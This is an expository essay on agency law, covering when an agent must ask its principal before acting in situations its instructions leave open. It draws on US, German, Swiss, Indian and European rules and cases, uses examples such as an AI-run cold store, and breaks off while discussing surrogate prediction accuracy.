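# When an agent must ask before acting in a situation its instructions do not cover

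## Agents, principals and situations that instructions do not cover

The law of agency covers people who act for others. The person who acts is the agent. The principal is the person or organisation, such as a firm, that the agent acts for and that has the right to direct the agent. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) introduces the subject with two examples. A shareholder who cannot attend the annual meeting signs a proxy so that someone else can cast the votes, and a landowner about to travel round the world gives a broker a power of attorney to sell the land and sign the papers.

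Much of agency law concerns outsiders, for instance whether a buyer of land can hold the owner to a contract that the owner's broker signed. A smaller part concerns the principal and the agent, including the old problem of what an agent should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose a broker has orders to sell a whole estate, but a buyer wants only half and the owner is at sea. Should the broker sell, refuse, or try to reach the owner first? AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, run into similar situations.

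### What makes someone an agent

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), whose Reporter, or principal drafter, was Deborah DeMott of Duke University. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its restatements summarise, in numbered sections, rules that courts have built up case by case. They are not statutes, but courts rely on them heavily. Seven states have put many of the general doctrines of agency into legislation, though according to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, outcomes in those states often match those under the common law.

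Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person shows a wish for another to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other agrees. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must serve the principal's interests in the matter and not the agent's own. All of these elements must be present. When California's elected officials declined to defend a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, its proponents tried to defend it on appeal, but in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that they were not the state's agents. One of the Court's reasons, which DeMott (2015) highlights in *Defining agency and its scope*, was that the proponents "answer to no one", so they had no principal entitled to instruct them.

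The word "agent" has looser uses outside law. Economists apply it to anyone whom another person engages to perform a service and make some of the decisions. Philosophers apply it to any being with purposes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change its surroundings. Unlike the legal definition, none of these requires a continuing right to give the agent orders.

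### Why instructions control an agent, and why they run out

An instruction is a direction from the principal about what the agent should do. The principal can give instructions at the outset or at any later point in the relationship, and can end the agent's authority even if doing so breaks a contract. In section 8.09, the American Law Institute requires the agent to comply with the principal's lawful instructions about the work and to stay within actual authority.

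Actual authority is an agent's power to act for the principal, based on a reasonable understanding of what the principal said or did. An agent gets no authority from a wish the principal never conveyed, or from a sincere belief that a reasonable person in the agent's place would not share. Actual authority also covers some acts that the instructions don't mention. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent told to drive a parcel across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console.

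Instructions have such force partly because the principal bears the consequences of what the agent does. When an agent with authority signs a contract, the contract binds the principal, who may never have seen it. DeMott also describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some fiduciaries, such as trustees, are substitutes who decide what would be best for the person they serve. An agent therefore has to work out what this principal wants now, and one who follows a better plan instead is no longer doing the job. An agent who goes beyond the instructions may also owe the principal money. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a document spends $150, and owes the extra $50 if the overspending falls outside the agent's authority.

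No set of instructions is complete. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe an employer who gives an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, wants it in an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. FedEx costs $150, UPS $100 and the postal service $75, and the employer has not said which to use. A longer instruction could have named the carrier but would still have left something out, such as what to do if snow shuts the depot. Even perfect wording would not remove the problem, because an agent with detailed and unmistakable orders still "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action", according to a Restatement comment that Desai and Riedl quote.

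Carelessness only partly explains why instructions leave out exceptions. Greenawalt (1997), in *From the Bottom Up*, a study of everyday orders, observes that people constantly give orders without stating the exceptions. A parent who sends a child upstairs for fifteen minutes does not want the child to stay there if a bear comes through the window, but no parent would think of saying so. Stating exceptions can also distract the people who must follow the order. A basketball coach with seconds left to play does not want the players thinking about them. Programmers have the same trouble with the objectives they write for AI systems, and Riedl and Desai call the problem under-specification in both fields.

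The duty of loyalty fills some of the gaps in an agent's instructions. It rules out actions that serve the agent instead of the principal, so the principal need not list every form of self-dealing. It helps much less when an agent must choose between two equally loyal courses of action, which is the choice an honest agent tends to face when the instructions do not cover a situation.

### The menagerie and the missing horse

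An example of DeMott's shows how quickly this can happen. The owner of a menagerie tells its manager to buy no more horses, and then one of the horses dies. It is then unclear whether the manager may buy another.

Read literally, the order forbids replacing the dead horse, because a replacement is a purchase. But "no more" can also mean no more horses than the menagerie already had. If it had six on the day of the order, a manager who replaces the dead one still has only six. Much depends on why the owner gave the order. If the stables were full, the death has freed a stall and the reason no longer applies. If money was short, it is presumably still short. If the owner had tired of horses and meant to let their number dwindle, a replacement would defeat that purpose.

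The manager may well know which of these it was, from conversations at the time or from the accounts. Then there is little difficulty, because an agent should interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably seem to want when the agent acts. Otherwise, the manager is left with an order that fits the event badly, from an owner who quite possibly never considered a death.

A gap is a situation that calls for a decision but that the principal's instructions do not address. An agent may still have authority to act in a gap, because authority rests on what the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants, given everything the principal has said and done. That belief may be well founded even when no instruction mentions the case.

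### Four situations that resemble a gap

An ambiguous instruction addresses the situation, but its words can be read in more than one way. In Greenawalt's example, a coach whose team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left tells the players not to shoot. One of them, Cheryl, is then unguarded under the basket, with a shot she nearly always makes. If asked beforehand about shots like that, the coach might have said that the ban covered every shot, or that an easy one was fine. Either way the coach had a meaning, and Cheryl has to work out what it was. But the coach might instead have said, "I wasn't thinking of those." In that case the instruction has a gap, and Cheryl can only infer what the coach would want, because the coach meant nothing about such shots.

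These replies are worth distinguishing because they affect what the evidence can show, though Greenawalt discusses them all under one heading and a player with a second to decide can hardly separate them. The coach's earlier remarks may show what she meant by "don't shoot", but if she meant nothing about easy shots, they are only clues to what she would have said. How to classify the menagerie owner's order likewise depends on what the owner would have answered on the day if the manager had raised the possibility of a death. If an instruction really is ambiguous, an agent who reads it sensibly has some protection. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) put the loss on the principal when an agent adopts a reasonable interpretation that differs from the one the principal intended.

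When a principal deliberately leaves a decision to the agent, the instruction can look as if it has a gap, because it does not say what to do. Greenawalt imagines a householder, Georgia, who tells her housekeeper, Kent, to buy meat that is "reasonably priced" and adds that he knows best about such things. This instruction has no gap, because Georgia has left the price to Kent's judgment. If he telephones her about every joint of beef, he hands back work that she meant to delegate. He can decide for himself what price is reasonable, though she would not accept wild extravagance.

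An instruction may fit the situation when the principal gives it but no longer fit after circumstances change. Suppose Georgia goes away, leaving Kent an order to fetch soup meat every Monday from one particular shop, and the shop burns down. (The soup meat is borrowed from Francis Lieber, who wrote on legal interpretation in the 1830s.) Months later the city rations food, and meat of any kind becomes an extravagance. Kent's instruction is precise, but the fire has made part of it impossible to carry out and rationing has made the rest unwise. The American Law Institute's rule for extreme cases of this kind, in section 3.09, is that actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent to the action.

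A fire like this one may leave a gap in Kent's instructions, if Georgia never indicated a second shop. But Kent has to notice that part of the order has lapsed before he can see that he has a decision to make, and an agent who keeps obeying a lapsed order never notices the gap. Greenawalt admits that the line between carrying out an order in new conditions and treating it as no longer in force is blurry. The menagerie case is close to that line, though its manager, unlike Kent after the fire, can still obey to the letter by buying nothing.

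An agent who merely thinks an instruction is mistaken is still covered by it. Suppose Cheryl knows that the coach meant to forbid every shot, even easy ones, but shoots anyway because she is sure the basket will help the team win. On Greenawalt's account, this is disobedience, even though she shares the coach's aim. She might be justified, but not on the ground that the coach left the matter open. An agent who has time can object and ask the principal to reconsider. Afterwards, an agent may be tempted to excuse the disobedience by claiming that the instruction left a gap, as in "you never said anything about a shot that easy."

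### Ask, act or hold

An agent whose instructions do not cover a situation can ask, or escalate, which means passing the decision up to someone entitled to make it. It can also act on inferred wishes, meaning what it has reason to think the principal would say if asked now. Or it can take a holding action, a step that prevents loss and keeps the principal's options open until an answer comes. The menagerie manager, for example, could telephone the owner, buy a horse, or pay a dealer a small deposit to reserve one for a week. An agent can combine these options, and a holding action makes most sense alongside a question.

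Doing nothing is not always safe. If the stall can stand empty for a month without harm, waiting is a holding action. Where delay does damage, waiting is as much a decision as acting, though the agent may not notice making it.

Under-escalation is acting when the agent should have asked, as when the manager guesses at the owner's wishes and buys an expensive stallion. Over-escalation is asking when the agent should have acted, as when the manager calls the owner about each bale of hay. Neither error depends on how things turn out. The owner may detest the replacement horse even though the manager had good reason to buy it, and Desai and Riedl note that a principal who grants wide discretion remains bound by the agent's reasonable acts even if the principal regrets them. A guess that turns out well may still have settled a question that was the owner's to decide.

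The same choices arise in an invented case where software replaces the manager. AI agents run a cold store that holds fruit for absent owners. On a Saturday the cooling weakens, and a buyer offers 60% of the market price for the fruit. No instruction covers this. Scholars disagree about whether AI agents are agents in law. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* starts from the rule that a principal or agent must be a person, whereas Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct existing doctrines can attribute to human principals.

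The agents' instructions in the cold store case do not cover whether to sell fruit that is at risk. This gap differs from a vague instruction, such as to sell at a "fair" price, which the agents would have to interpret, and from an instruction to use their own judgement about sales, which would make the choice theirs. They can ask the owners, who may not see a message before Monday. They can sell, but that would replace a possible loss with a certain loss of 40% against the market price, and they probably could not undo it. Or they can call a repair firm, move the most delicate fruit to the coldest part of the store and ask the buyer to keep the offer open. Whether 60% of the market price is a good offer depends on how fast the fruit is warming and how soon somebody can repair the cooling, and on Saturday the agents may know both only roughly.

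## When the law requires an agent to ask first

Several legal systems require a human agent to at least send the principal a message, even if the principal may not see it right away. The owners of the fruit in the cold store, for example, may not see a message before Monday, but somebody can still send it on Saturday. Legal systems word this duty differently, and the wording matters most when the principal is slow to reply or the agent has no instruction that fits.

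### Three statutes

India has the shortest text. Under *Section 214 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, an agent "in cases of difficulty" must use "all reasonable diligence" to communicate with the principal and get instructions. The section does not define difficulty. It does not depend on an existing order, so it presumably covers an agent with no instructions on the point as well as one with puzzling instructions. It requires only effort, so an agent who writes, telephones and tries the principal's office has complied even if nobody answers. The section has no rule for what the agent may do after that.

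Section 665 of the German Civil Code allows an agent to depart from instructions if it may assume that the principal, knowing the facts, would approve. The agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision "unless postponement entails danger", in the translation in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another* (2021). The code places this rule among those on unpaid services, but section 675 extends it to people paid to manage another's affairs. Section 27, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002), also applies it to the boards of associations.

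Article 397 of Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* (1911) lets an agent depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent the agent from getting the principal's permission and the agent can safely assume the principal would have given it.

Under both codes, an agent who feels sure of the answer must still ask if there is a chance to. The codes differ on when the agent may act without waiting for an answer. Suppose a homeowner orders a caretaker to have the house painted white, but the supplier has only cream, which the caretaker knows the owner likes just as well. If the owner can be reached by telephone, the caretaker must call under either code. If the owner is on a month's trek without a telephone, the Swiss text allows the cream paint, because the caretaker cannot get permission and can safely assume it. Read literally, the German text requires the caretaker to wait, because danger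 is the only excuse it gives for not waiting and a house comes to no harm by staying unpainted for a month. A court might well be more lenient about paint.

### What happens when the principal does not answer

None of the three statutes deals properly with a principal who receives the question and ignores it. *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009), better known as the Draft Common Frame of Reference, has a fuller scheme that covers the whole exchange between agent and principal, including the principal's side. European legal scholars wrote it as a possible model for legislation, with some funding from the European Commission, and no court has to follow it.

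The draft distinguishes two kinds of request. Under article IV.D.-3:102, an agent who does not know enough about the principal's interests to do the job properly must request information. Under article 4:102, an agent who learns something that calls for a decision by the principal must ask for a direction. For example, the manager of a menagerie needs information if he or she does not know why the owner stopped buying horses, but needs a direction if a horse has died and somebody must decide whether to replace it. Article 2:101 obliges the principal to answer both kinds of request, as part of a general obligation to co-operate.

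If the principal fails to give a direction, article 4:103 lets the agent either use the ordinary remedies for a broken obligation or carry on, guided by the "expectations, preferences and priorities" that the principal might reasonably be expected to have. The agent must work these out from the information and directions it has gathered so far. If it carries on, it can claim a proportionate adjustment of its price and of the time allowed. Article 4:104 gives the same freedom to an agent who has to act before it can reach the principal or before the answer arrives. Neither article sets how long the agent must wait before silence counts as a failure to reply.

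Under Article 3:201, an act outside the mandate has the same consequences between agent and principal as one within it if the agent has a reasonable ground for acting on the principal's behalf, has had no reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes, and has no reason to know that the act goes against them. As in Germany and Switzerland, a good guess does not excuse an agent who could have asked. The draft applies a similar test to a volunteer with no mandate, such as a neighbour who mends an absent owner's roof. The neighbour has no reasonable ground for stepping in if they had a reasonable chance to find out what the owner wanted and did not take it.

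### Departures from instructions and pure gaps

As worded, the German and Swiss provisions apply only when an agent wants to depart from an instruction, so they do not cover a gap, where there is no instruction to depart from. The order for white paint is an instruction, but if the painters find rotten window frames and the owner never mentioned repairs, the caretaker has a gap.

A duty to ask before departing from an order does not necessarily apply when the instructions do not cover a situation. An agent who departs from an order overrides a wish that the principal expressed, but one who fills a gap may simply be doing the job. The nineteenth-century treatise writer Parsons, in *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, gave no fixed rule for agents with partial instructions or none. He wrote that their duty depends on the intention and understanding of the parties,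 which the circumstances may reveal.

Other provisions cover some of these cases. Section 666 of the German code requires an agent to give the principal the necessary reports, so a German caretaker may have to mention the rotten frames even if section 665 does not apply. In Switzerland, article 396 determines the scope of an undefined mandate by the nature of the business, but it also requires special authority to settle a dispute, accept arbitration, take on liabilities under bills of exchange, sell or mortgage land, or make gifts. An agent whose instructions do not mention one of these acts must ask the principal first, even if the act would be sensible. Only the Indian section and the European draft clearly apply to ordinary situations that the instructions do not cover.

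### How common-law courts reach a similar duty

English law has no general counterpart to section 214, but its courts reach much the same result by requiring agents to take care and by limiting the protection they give to agents who misread an order.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes payments, and that the law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into their contract. That duty applies only where the contract leaves the bank some latitude. For example, if the customer has not chosen a method of transfer, the bank must choose one carefully. If the customer's instructions are unclear, reasonable care may require the bank to ask what the customer means.

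The judgment recounts *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), in which a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him about the mismatch. The House of Lords disagreed about whether the bank had been careless on the facts, but expressed no doubt that such a duty existed.

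The law treats a clear order differently. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her bank account to the United Arab Emirates in two payments. The bank telephoned her before each one, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to hold back her unequivocal order, even if it had reason to suspect fraud. A bank that receives a valid instruction must carry it out promptly and need not consider whether the payment is wise.

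For a long time, the law favoured the agent when an order was ambiguous. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them to get a suitable ship. The agents shipped about 400 tons, and he refused it because he had meant a single cargo of roughly 500. The House of Lords reversed the lower court and found for the agents, because the letter could fairly be read their way and they had acted on that reading in good faith. It did not fault them for failing to write back to ask what he meant, which would have taken weeks each way.

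American courts have set a tighter limit. The American Law Institute's second *Restatement* of agency protects an agent who misreads an ambiguous order only if the agent had no notice of the facts that made it ambiguous. An agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act and must ask. A Missouri court quoted this passage in a stockbroker's case, *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, and the Arizona Court of Appeals based its decision in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) on it.

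William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold some land for $18,000, with $5,000 down and the rest in monthly instalments of $200 or more. A title company acted as escrow agent, receiving the buyers' payments and passing them on. Gardenhire told it to pay his share of each monthly instalment to his former wife, to support their three children. In 1963 the buyers paid off the whole balance of $9,749.31, and the company sent the money to her without consulting him. A year later he found that the children were in foster homes. He tried to cancel the payments, but the company had already paid out all the money. The appeal court held that the company should have contacted him before it paid out a lump sum.

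The court called the instructions ambiguous, but it seems more accurate to say that they had a gap. They were clear about the monthly payments, and Gardenhire had given no direction about a lump sum, although the sale contract allowed the buyers to pay early. If they did have a gap, the ambiguity rule already requires an agent to ask about some gaps, at least where the agent can see that the situation differs from the one the principal had in mind.

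### Did faster communication raise the standard?

The Indian Act and *Ireland v Livingston* both date from 1872, when waiting for an answer from a principal overseas could mean losing a season's trade. A century later, an English judge connected the law on asking with technology in the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay when it receives specified documents. When the buyers learned that the ship and its cargo were lost, they got an Indian court to forbid the Punjab and Sind Bank to pay. European Asian Bank then sued in England and sought judgment without a full trial.

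In a passage about agents in general that later courts quote, Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that an agent expects to act on its instructions without further inquiry. But he thought that if an order is ambiguous on its face, it "may well be right" for the agent to have it clarified if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him". The remark is cautious and covers only ambiguity that the agent can see. The Supreme Court nevertheless quoted it with approval in *Philipp*, to show that an agent who relies on its own reading of an order must do so reasonably.

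A court in Ceylon decided an earlier case, *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), the other way. A London merchant had cabled his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent took this to mean that he should also accept the renewed offer, and he did. He could easily have asked what the merchant meant, since the parties cabled each other constantly and the seller in Colombo once answered a cable from London the next day. The court still held the merchant bound, applying the old rule that an honest and fair reading of an ambiguous message binds the principal.

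*Majeed* is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the seller was trying to enforce the contract, and an agent owes the duty to ask to the principal, not to the seller. A seller generally cannot read the cables between a buyer and the buyer's agent, so it has a good claim to protection whether or not the agent should have asked.

Faster communication has changed what the duty requires more than how courts and statutes word it. "All reasonable diligence" meant a letter in 1872 and now means a telephone call, an email and perhaps a second call. Agents can less often claim they had no chance to ask. But faster communication doesn't help an agent who sees only one meaning in an order and so has no reason to ask. It also increases the number of transactions. In a cheque fraud case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, Lord Justice May expected banks to stop and inquire only rarely, given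 the vast number of cheques they handled each day.

### When the duty arises

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.4, which most US states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to consult the client reasonably about how to pursue the client's aims. According to the comment on the rule, whether the lawyer must do so before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible it is to consult. A lawyer who has to make an instant decision during a trial may make it alone, but must tell the client afterwards. When the other side offers to settle, the lawyer must promptly pass the offer on, unless the client has already indicated whether it would be acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to decide.

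Together, the comment, statutes and cases suggest that an agent's duty to ask first depends on how much doubt there is, how important the matter is, whether the action can be undone, whether the agent can reach the principal, and how much time there is.

The duty to ask always requires some doubt, but courts differ on how much. For ambiguous orders, the American rule requires only that the agent should see a second way to read the order. English judges have required more before a bank must query a payment order that looks regular but may come from a customer's dishonest employee. Lord Justice Parker said a reasonable banker would have to see a "serious or real possibility" of fraud, though not a probability. The higher threshold makes sense because bank customers depend on prompt payment.

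Importance appears in the Model Rule and, less directly, in the European draft, where the care an agent owes depends partly on the nature and size of the risks. None of these texts names irreversibility as a separate test, but most of the acts on the Swiss list, such as selling land or giving property away, would be hard for a principal to undo. And in *Gardenhire* the problem was that a single payment used up money the principal would otherwise have kept some control over, since he could stop the monthly payments on sixty days' notice.

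Whether the agent can reach the principal matters even in emergencies. In an 1872 decision summarised by swarblaw, the Privy Council held that a ship's master could not sell an absent owner's goods on his own judgment if he could communicate with the owner. The usual excuse for not waiting is lack of time, as in the German exception for danger. Whether there is time depends as much on the harm delay would cause as on how long a reply would take. If the principal takes three days to reply, the agent can wait for an answer when the decision is due in a week, but not when it is due tonight.

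An agent should weigh these considerations together. An agent in mild doubt about something small and easy to reverse can usually go ahead, but one with the same doubt about giving away the principal's house should telephone the principal first, and try other numbers if there is no answer.

### What counts as asking

An agent in India must seek instructions, and one in Germany must give notice and await a decision, so merely reporting an event satisfies neither rule. Model Rule 1.4 also requires a lawyer to explain a matter well enough for the client to make an informed decision. Under article 4:101 of the European draft, an agent must also warn the principal if a direction would add significantly to cost or time, or would harm the principal's interests.

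A proper question therefore states the facts, the options with their likely consequences, and the time by which the agent needs an answer. None of these rules includes a deadline, so that part is an inference. But without one, a principal might reply on Saturday about an offer that lapsed on Friday.

The agent also has to write clearly. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case, the plaintiff understood his agents' words to mean that a cargo would go to Bombay at 25 cents, except for 25,000 cases that would go on to Calcutta at 21½ cents. The charter did not provide for that, and he put his loss at $2,655. Courts have been forgiving towards agents who misread a principal's terse message. A principal who misreads an agent's message can make much the same complaint about unclear wording, and an agent writing to ask a question can usually add a sentence to clarify it.

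Agents often add what they will do if they hear nothing, and the legal effect of this varies. Under section 665, a German agent must wait for the principal's decision, so it cannot treat silence as approval merely because it announced a deadline. Silence counts for more under the European draft. Under article 5:101, an agent may even become the other party to the principal's own contract, for instance by buying the goods it was supposed to sell, if it disclosed that intention, asked for consent and met no objection. If the principal is a consumer, silence is not enough.

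### What follows if the agent does not ask

The usual remedy for failing to ask is damages. According to the Washington Supreme Court (1911), an agent who exceeds its authority or neglects its work must pay for the damage the breach causes. Under the Swiss code, if an agent departs from instructions without meeting the two conditions and this causes the principal a loss, the agent is treated as having done the job only if it compensates the principal. Both rules require a loss that resulted from the breach, so an agent who fails to ask but does exactly what the principal would have wanted has broken a duty but may owe nothing.

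A bank can also lose the right to charge a payment to its customer's account. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023) explains that this happens when the bank should have queried an order from the customer's dishonest agent but paid without doing so, because it then acted without the customer's authority. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright adds that if the order was honest, the bank had authority even though it never checked. Failing to ask and acting without authority are therefore separate faults.

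The principal can also forgive an agent who made a contract without a mandate to do so. Under the European draft, ratifying the contract releases the agent from liability, unless the principal promptly reserves the right to complain. A principal can ratify a contract without intending to. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a merchant rejected a purchase by his agent but later dealt with part of the goods and accounted for them at the contract price. The court held that he had ratified the contract.

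An agent can also be liable for hesitating unnecessarily. The judgment in *Philipp* describes a New Zealand bank that refused to make a payment because it reasonably believed the money was tainted by a breach of trust. The bank had no evidence of actual wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that its reasonable belief was no defence.

### A fallen sign and half an estate

As a test case, suppose a broker has orders to sell a whole estate for £2 million, and the owner, who is at sea, answers emails in about five days.

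One night a storm blows down the sale board at the gate. The broker's instructions do not mention boards, which leaves a gap, but the owner would almost certainly want a new one. It costs only £60, and the broker can take it down again. This is not a case of difficulty in the Indian sense, and there is no order to depart from under the German or Swiss code. The broker should put up a new board and list the £60 in the next account. Asking first would leave the estate without a sign for five days and give the owner a chore.

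On a Monday, a buyer offers £1.1 million for the half of the estate that includes the river frontage. The offer lapses at noon on Friday. The doubt is serious, the sum is large and a land sale is hard to reverse, so the broker has to try to reach the owner at once. An email alone would not be reasonable diligence, because the owner usually takes five days to reply and the broker has four. The broker should also ring the shipping company, try the owner's solicitor and, as a holding action, ask the buyer for another week. The message to the owner might give the price and the acreage, explain that the remaining half may be hard to sell without the river, list the options of accepting, refusing or proposing a price for the whole estate, and ask for an answer by ten on Friday.

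Suppose the buyer will not wait and the owner has not replied by Friday morning. An order to sell the whole is an instruction, so selling half would be a departure under the German and Swiss codes. The German exception depends on whether losing a buyer is a "danger", which is debatable because the owner would still have the land. Under the Swiss code, the broker could sell half only if he could safely assume that the owner would agree, and nothing in the orders supports that. The European draft lets an agent who cannot wait act on the principal's likely preferences, but the best evidence of those preferences is an order to sell everything. Unless the owner's earlier letters suggest otherwise, the broker should let the offer lapse. If the owner writes on Saturday that selling half would have been fine, a sale will have been lost, but it is hard to see what duty the broker would have broken.

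## When an agent may act on what the principal would have wanted

The broker who let the river frontage go had little evidence of what the owner would have said, but other agents have plenty. Someone who has sold one grower's pears for ten years can probably guess her answer to most questions about pears, and may see no point in asking her. Under American law, the agent's authority can rest on a reasonable guess of this kind.

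### How section 2.02 works

Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's third *Restatement*, which Open Casebook reprints, an agent has actual authority to take actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and actions "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In both cases, the test is what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act.

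The agent starts with the principal's words and conduct. If the agent knows what the principal meant by them, that meaning governs, even if it is unusual. For example, if a grower calls her whole crop "apples" and her agent knows this, her instruction to sell the apples also authorises the sale of her pears. If the agent knows of no special meaning, the agent interprets the words and conduct as a reasonable person in the agent's position would in context. That context includes the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty.

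The agent must also understand the principal's objectives. That understanding is reasonable if it fits what the principal has said and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances that created the agency. Open Casebook gives the example of someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The repairer needs no separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but has no authority to open a laboratory for new braking technology. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign the agreement.

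The principal's likely approval is therefore not enough to authorize an act. If an agent buying rare books for a collector sees a cheap car that the collector would love, the agent has no authority to buy it, because the collector did not hire the agent to find cars. Trans-Lex's *agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on cross-border commercial law, likewise extends authority only to acts reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it was granted.

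An agent's reading of its principal's objectives must be reasonable at the time it acts. If selling the fruit in the cold store is a reasonable reading of an owner's objectives on Saturday morning, the sale remains authorised even if an engineer mends the cooling an hour later. But the agent must also use whatever it has learned since it took the job. If the repair firm promises at ten o'clock to come by noon, an agent that had good reason to sell at nine may no longer have one.

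### Gaps and the agent's own interests

DeMott treats the agent's fiduciary duty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. The agent should act as the principal would have acted, which may differ from what the agent would do with its own property. The same duty bars an agent from using a gap in its instructions for its own benefit. Suppose the company that runs the cold store also owns a juice factory, and sells the warming fruit to the factory at 60% of the market price, the same as the outside buyer's price. A reasonable agent would not take an owner's silence as permission to trade with itself, even at that matching price.

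Commodity brokers who receive a large order are similarly tempted to buy on their own account before filling it. A broker who does this competes with its principal, the client. DeMott explains that this breaches the duty of loyalty unless the client consents, and that it can also push the price against the client.

Principals can sign away some of this protection. Auction houses commonly reserve the right to consult experts about a work of art, even if the seller objects. A house that uses this right is acting on its own contractual authority, so it would be misleading to defend the decision as what the seller would have wanted.

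### Four standards in the cold store

People often defend a decision an agent made without asking by appealing to one of four different standards: the principal wanted it, it was for the principal's good, the principal approved it later, or anyone sensible would have agreed to it.

Relatives often have to decide for patients who cannot, and medical ethics has names for two of the standards they can use. Under "substituted judgment", the relative, or surrogate, makes the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. Under the "best interests" standard, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines it, the surrogate picks whatever most promotes the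 patient's well-being.

Suppose one grower's fruit in the cold store would fetch £100,000 at the market price, so the Saturday offer is £60,000. Suppose also that the fruit will be worthless if nobody repairs the cooling in time. If *p* is the probability of a timely repair, keeping the fruit is worth £100,000 × *p* on average, which is more than the offer only if *p* is above 0.6. The agents estimate that *p* is about 0.5.

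The grower's best interests, at least her financial ones, therefore favour selling, but her inferred wishes may differ. If she has twice refused discount offers because cheap fruit damages her label, the agents have good reason to think she would refuse this one. A reasonable grower who knew only the figures would probably sell, since a certain £60,000 is better than an even chance of £100,000 or nothing. The reasonable-grower standard can also conflict with her best interests. If her insurance pays £80,000 for spoiled fruit and nothing for fruit sold cheaply, keeping the fruit would bring her £90,000 on average, more than selling it would.

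Under Section 2.02, the agent should follow the grower's wishes, within the objectives of the agency. The section's "reasonable person" is someone in the agent's position, not the principal's, so a reasonable agent who knows that the grower is stubborn about her label must expect her to be stubborn if asked about it. Her financial interests and the habits of other growers are only evidence of what she would say, though they may be the best evidence available when a grower has never said anything relevant.

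Ratification is consent given afterwards. Under section 4.01 of the same *Restatement*, a principal who affirms an earlier act gives it the effect it would have had if the agent had been authorized. The principal must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction, so the grower cannot keep the £60,000 and refuse to hand over the fruit. She must also ratify before the buyer withdraws.

By Monday the grower knows whether an engineer came in time and whether the rest of the fruit in the store has rotted, neither of which the agents knew on Saturday. She will probably approve the sale if that fruit has rotted and reject it if it is fine. So although ratification can make up for a lack of authority, it is poor evidence that the agents were right to act. An agent who counts on it also takes a risk, because if the principal refuses, the buyer can generally claim compensation from the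 agent for presenting itself as authorized when it was not.

### The argument that a predictable answer needs no question

If an agent can predict the principal's answer, asking seems to waste everyone's time. The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent predicts the principal's answers well.
2. The agent knows when a prediction is unreliable, and asks in those cases.
3. The principal holds no relevant information that the agent lacks.
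4. The principal cares only about the result, and not about who decides.

It follows that when the agent is confident, asking takes time and changes nothing. All four premises are true, or nearly true, for the storm-damaged sale board, and an agent who rejected the argument altogether would have to phone the principal about matters as small as a bale of hay. The premises are less likely to be true the more personal or important the decision is.

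### How well people predict each other

Much of the evidence on how well people predict what others would want comes from medicine. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviews 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and their surrogates, usually relatives, separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

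The finding about conversations is less settled than the overall figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies in which the imagined patient has lost mental capacity, reports a median agreement of 71%. But it includes Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

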